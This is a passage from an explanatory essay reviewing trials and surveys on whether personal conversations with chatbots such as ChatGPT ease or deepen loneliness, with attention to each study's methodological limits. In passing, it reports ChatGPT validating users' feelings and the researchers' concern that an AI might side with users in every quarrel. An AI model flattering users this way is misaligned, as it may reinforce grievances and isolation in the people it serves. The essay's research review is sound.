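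The choice of a chatbot rose almost as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group, even though only about 10% of the open-ended group's conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. This complicates the claim in the paper's summary that preferences shifted "only when conversations turned personal". A few emotional conversations may be enough to cause the shift, or people may grow more willing to confide when they can choose the subject. The result matters for someone who normally asks a chatbot about emails, because the open-ended group is the closest to ordinary use. The evidence that people in this group turned away from other people is weaker, because their shift away from people was not significantly larger than in the non-personal group.

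The groups also differed at the start. Nearly 32% of the personal group would already have chosen a chatbot, compared with 20% of the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Dropouts may explain it, since the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked discussing private matters with a machine may have been more likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but this deals with only part of the problem.

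People were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end if ChatGPT had validated their feelings more often (odds ratio 1.98 per standard deviation). But the researchers did not randomise validation, and a person who brings more problems to a chatbot will receive more validation.

After a month of personal conversations, 72% of that group still said they would choose a person. These are only stated preferences, and in the same trial the assigned topic had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others. Habits might take longer than a month to change, or people might never act on these preferences.

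### A trial with people who carried on as usual

In a French trial in 2026, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half continued as usual, giving the trial a comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. The French trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

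The people who chatted found their AI conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov reports that they spent less time in person with friends and family.

This is the strongest evidence that regular personal conversations with a chatbot can do harm, because the people asked to have them were chosen at random. It is also close to ordinary use, since people could pick tools such as ChatGPT. But the harm may be small. According to the researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, far below what psychologists usually call a small effect. Li's much smaller trial may have found no harm because it could not detect such a slight effect.

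Before the trial, the researchers had set out reasons why talking to an AI might help or harm people. It might help them sort out their worries and return to their friends in a better state. It might also keep them thinking about their problems, replace time with others, or strengthen their grievances by siding with them in every quarrel. The results fit the more pessimistic predictions but don't show which of these things happened, because the researchers did not read the conversations.

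The chatbot may not have caused the harm. The comparison group had no daily task, so the cause could have been having to dwell on personal matters every day, with or without a reply. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would help settle this.

People in the trial also chatted daily because researchers asked them to. On most evenings, they may have had nothing pressing to discuss and had to look for a worry. The woman from the birthday dinner opened the chatbot because something had gone wrong, and one conversation on a bad night may have quite different effects from an assigned daily chat.

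### A year of ordinary use

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on Li's trial, surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year for a 2026 study. Participants used chatbots however they liked. The survey asked about using AI for companionship, which is narrower than using it for emotional support and probably includes companion apps.

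According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for company by a later one. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Social connection is a more stable sense of having ties to other people. Feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

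The article says that increased use "led to" isolation, but a survey can't establish cause, even when it records which came first. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small and similar in both directions. He also cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could explain it.

The survey followed people who had chosen to use chatbots, but it could not establish cause. The French trial could establish cause, but only for a habit that researchers had imposed. Because both point towards slightly more loneliness, it is harder to dismiss either result as a product of its method.

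### Feeling known

In Osmonbekov's article, Nicholas Epley, who studies social connection at the University of Chicago, explained why pleasant conversations with a chatbot might leave people lonely. He said these conversations create no meaningful connection because they don't give people the "sense of being known by another person" that they get from talking with someone.

A person can feel heard in a single conversation with a stranger, but being known requires someone who still knows them afterwards. A classmate who has read about a student's homesickness may ask about it when they meet in a corridor. Sam could also remember the homesickness, but only within the chat, and telling Sam did not make anyone on campus aware of it.

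Epley's explanation fits Li's results, but none of these studies tested it. To do so, the trials would have needed to ask people how well they felt their partner knew them, then check whether the answers accounted for the change in loneliness. It is also unclear how well anyone could get to know a random classmate from two weeks of texts. Perhaps the students became less lonely because they expected their partner to get to know them eventually.

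### Short-term relief, and people with nobody to text

Chatbots can ease loneliness for a while. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes experiments in which a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot made people feel significantly less lonely, about as much as talking to a person did. A chatbot told to be helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness less, and a useless chatbot had no effect.

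In a further experiment, people had such a conversation every day for a week and reported similar relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) adds that loneliness fell more among people who sent more messages. This is the opposite of the pattern among heavy ChatGPT users, but people again chose how much to write, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.046).

These findings conflict with Li's less than they appear to. A person can feel less lonely after each conversation and still give the same answers two weeks later about whether they lack companionship. Li compares the chatbot to a painkiller, which relieves a symptom without treating its cause. The comparison is fair, but relieving a symptom is still useful.

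Some people don't have a friendly classmate to write to instead of a chatbot, and someone who is housebound may have nobody else at all. In Li's trial, the researchers found each student a partner and told both to write every day. In *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, Freeland Fisher asks when an employer, school or community centre last did that for anyone.

Dunn thinks AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as some older adults. Nearly 1,000 older people in a New York pilot programme reported less loneliness after using a chatbot, according to Osmonbekov. This is encouraging, but attention from a programme's staff can also reduce loneliness. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people or isolate them further. She compares AI companions to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but should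 not replace proper food.

About a third of the student pairs in Li's trial exchanged contact details, so some of the benefit may have come from gaining a possible friend and not from the texting itself. That makes the trial a poor test of whether human messages are better than AI messages. But in ordinary life, the chance of making a friend is one of the main reasons to talk to a person rather than a chatbot.

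A chatbot can also help someone start such a conversation. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment from Dunn's laboratory, in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's encouraging manner did not seem to set them up for disappointment, since they rated the real conversation no differently, even when it did not go the way they had prepared for. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin.
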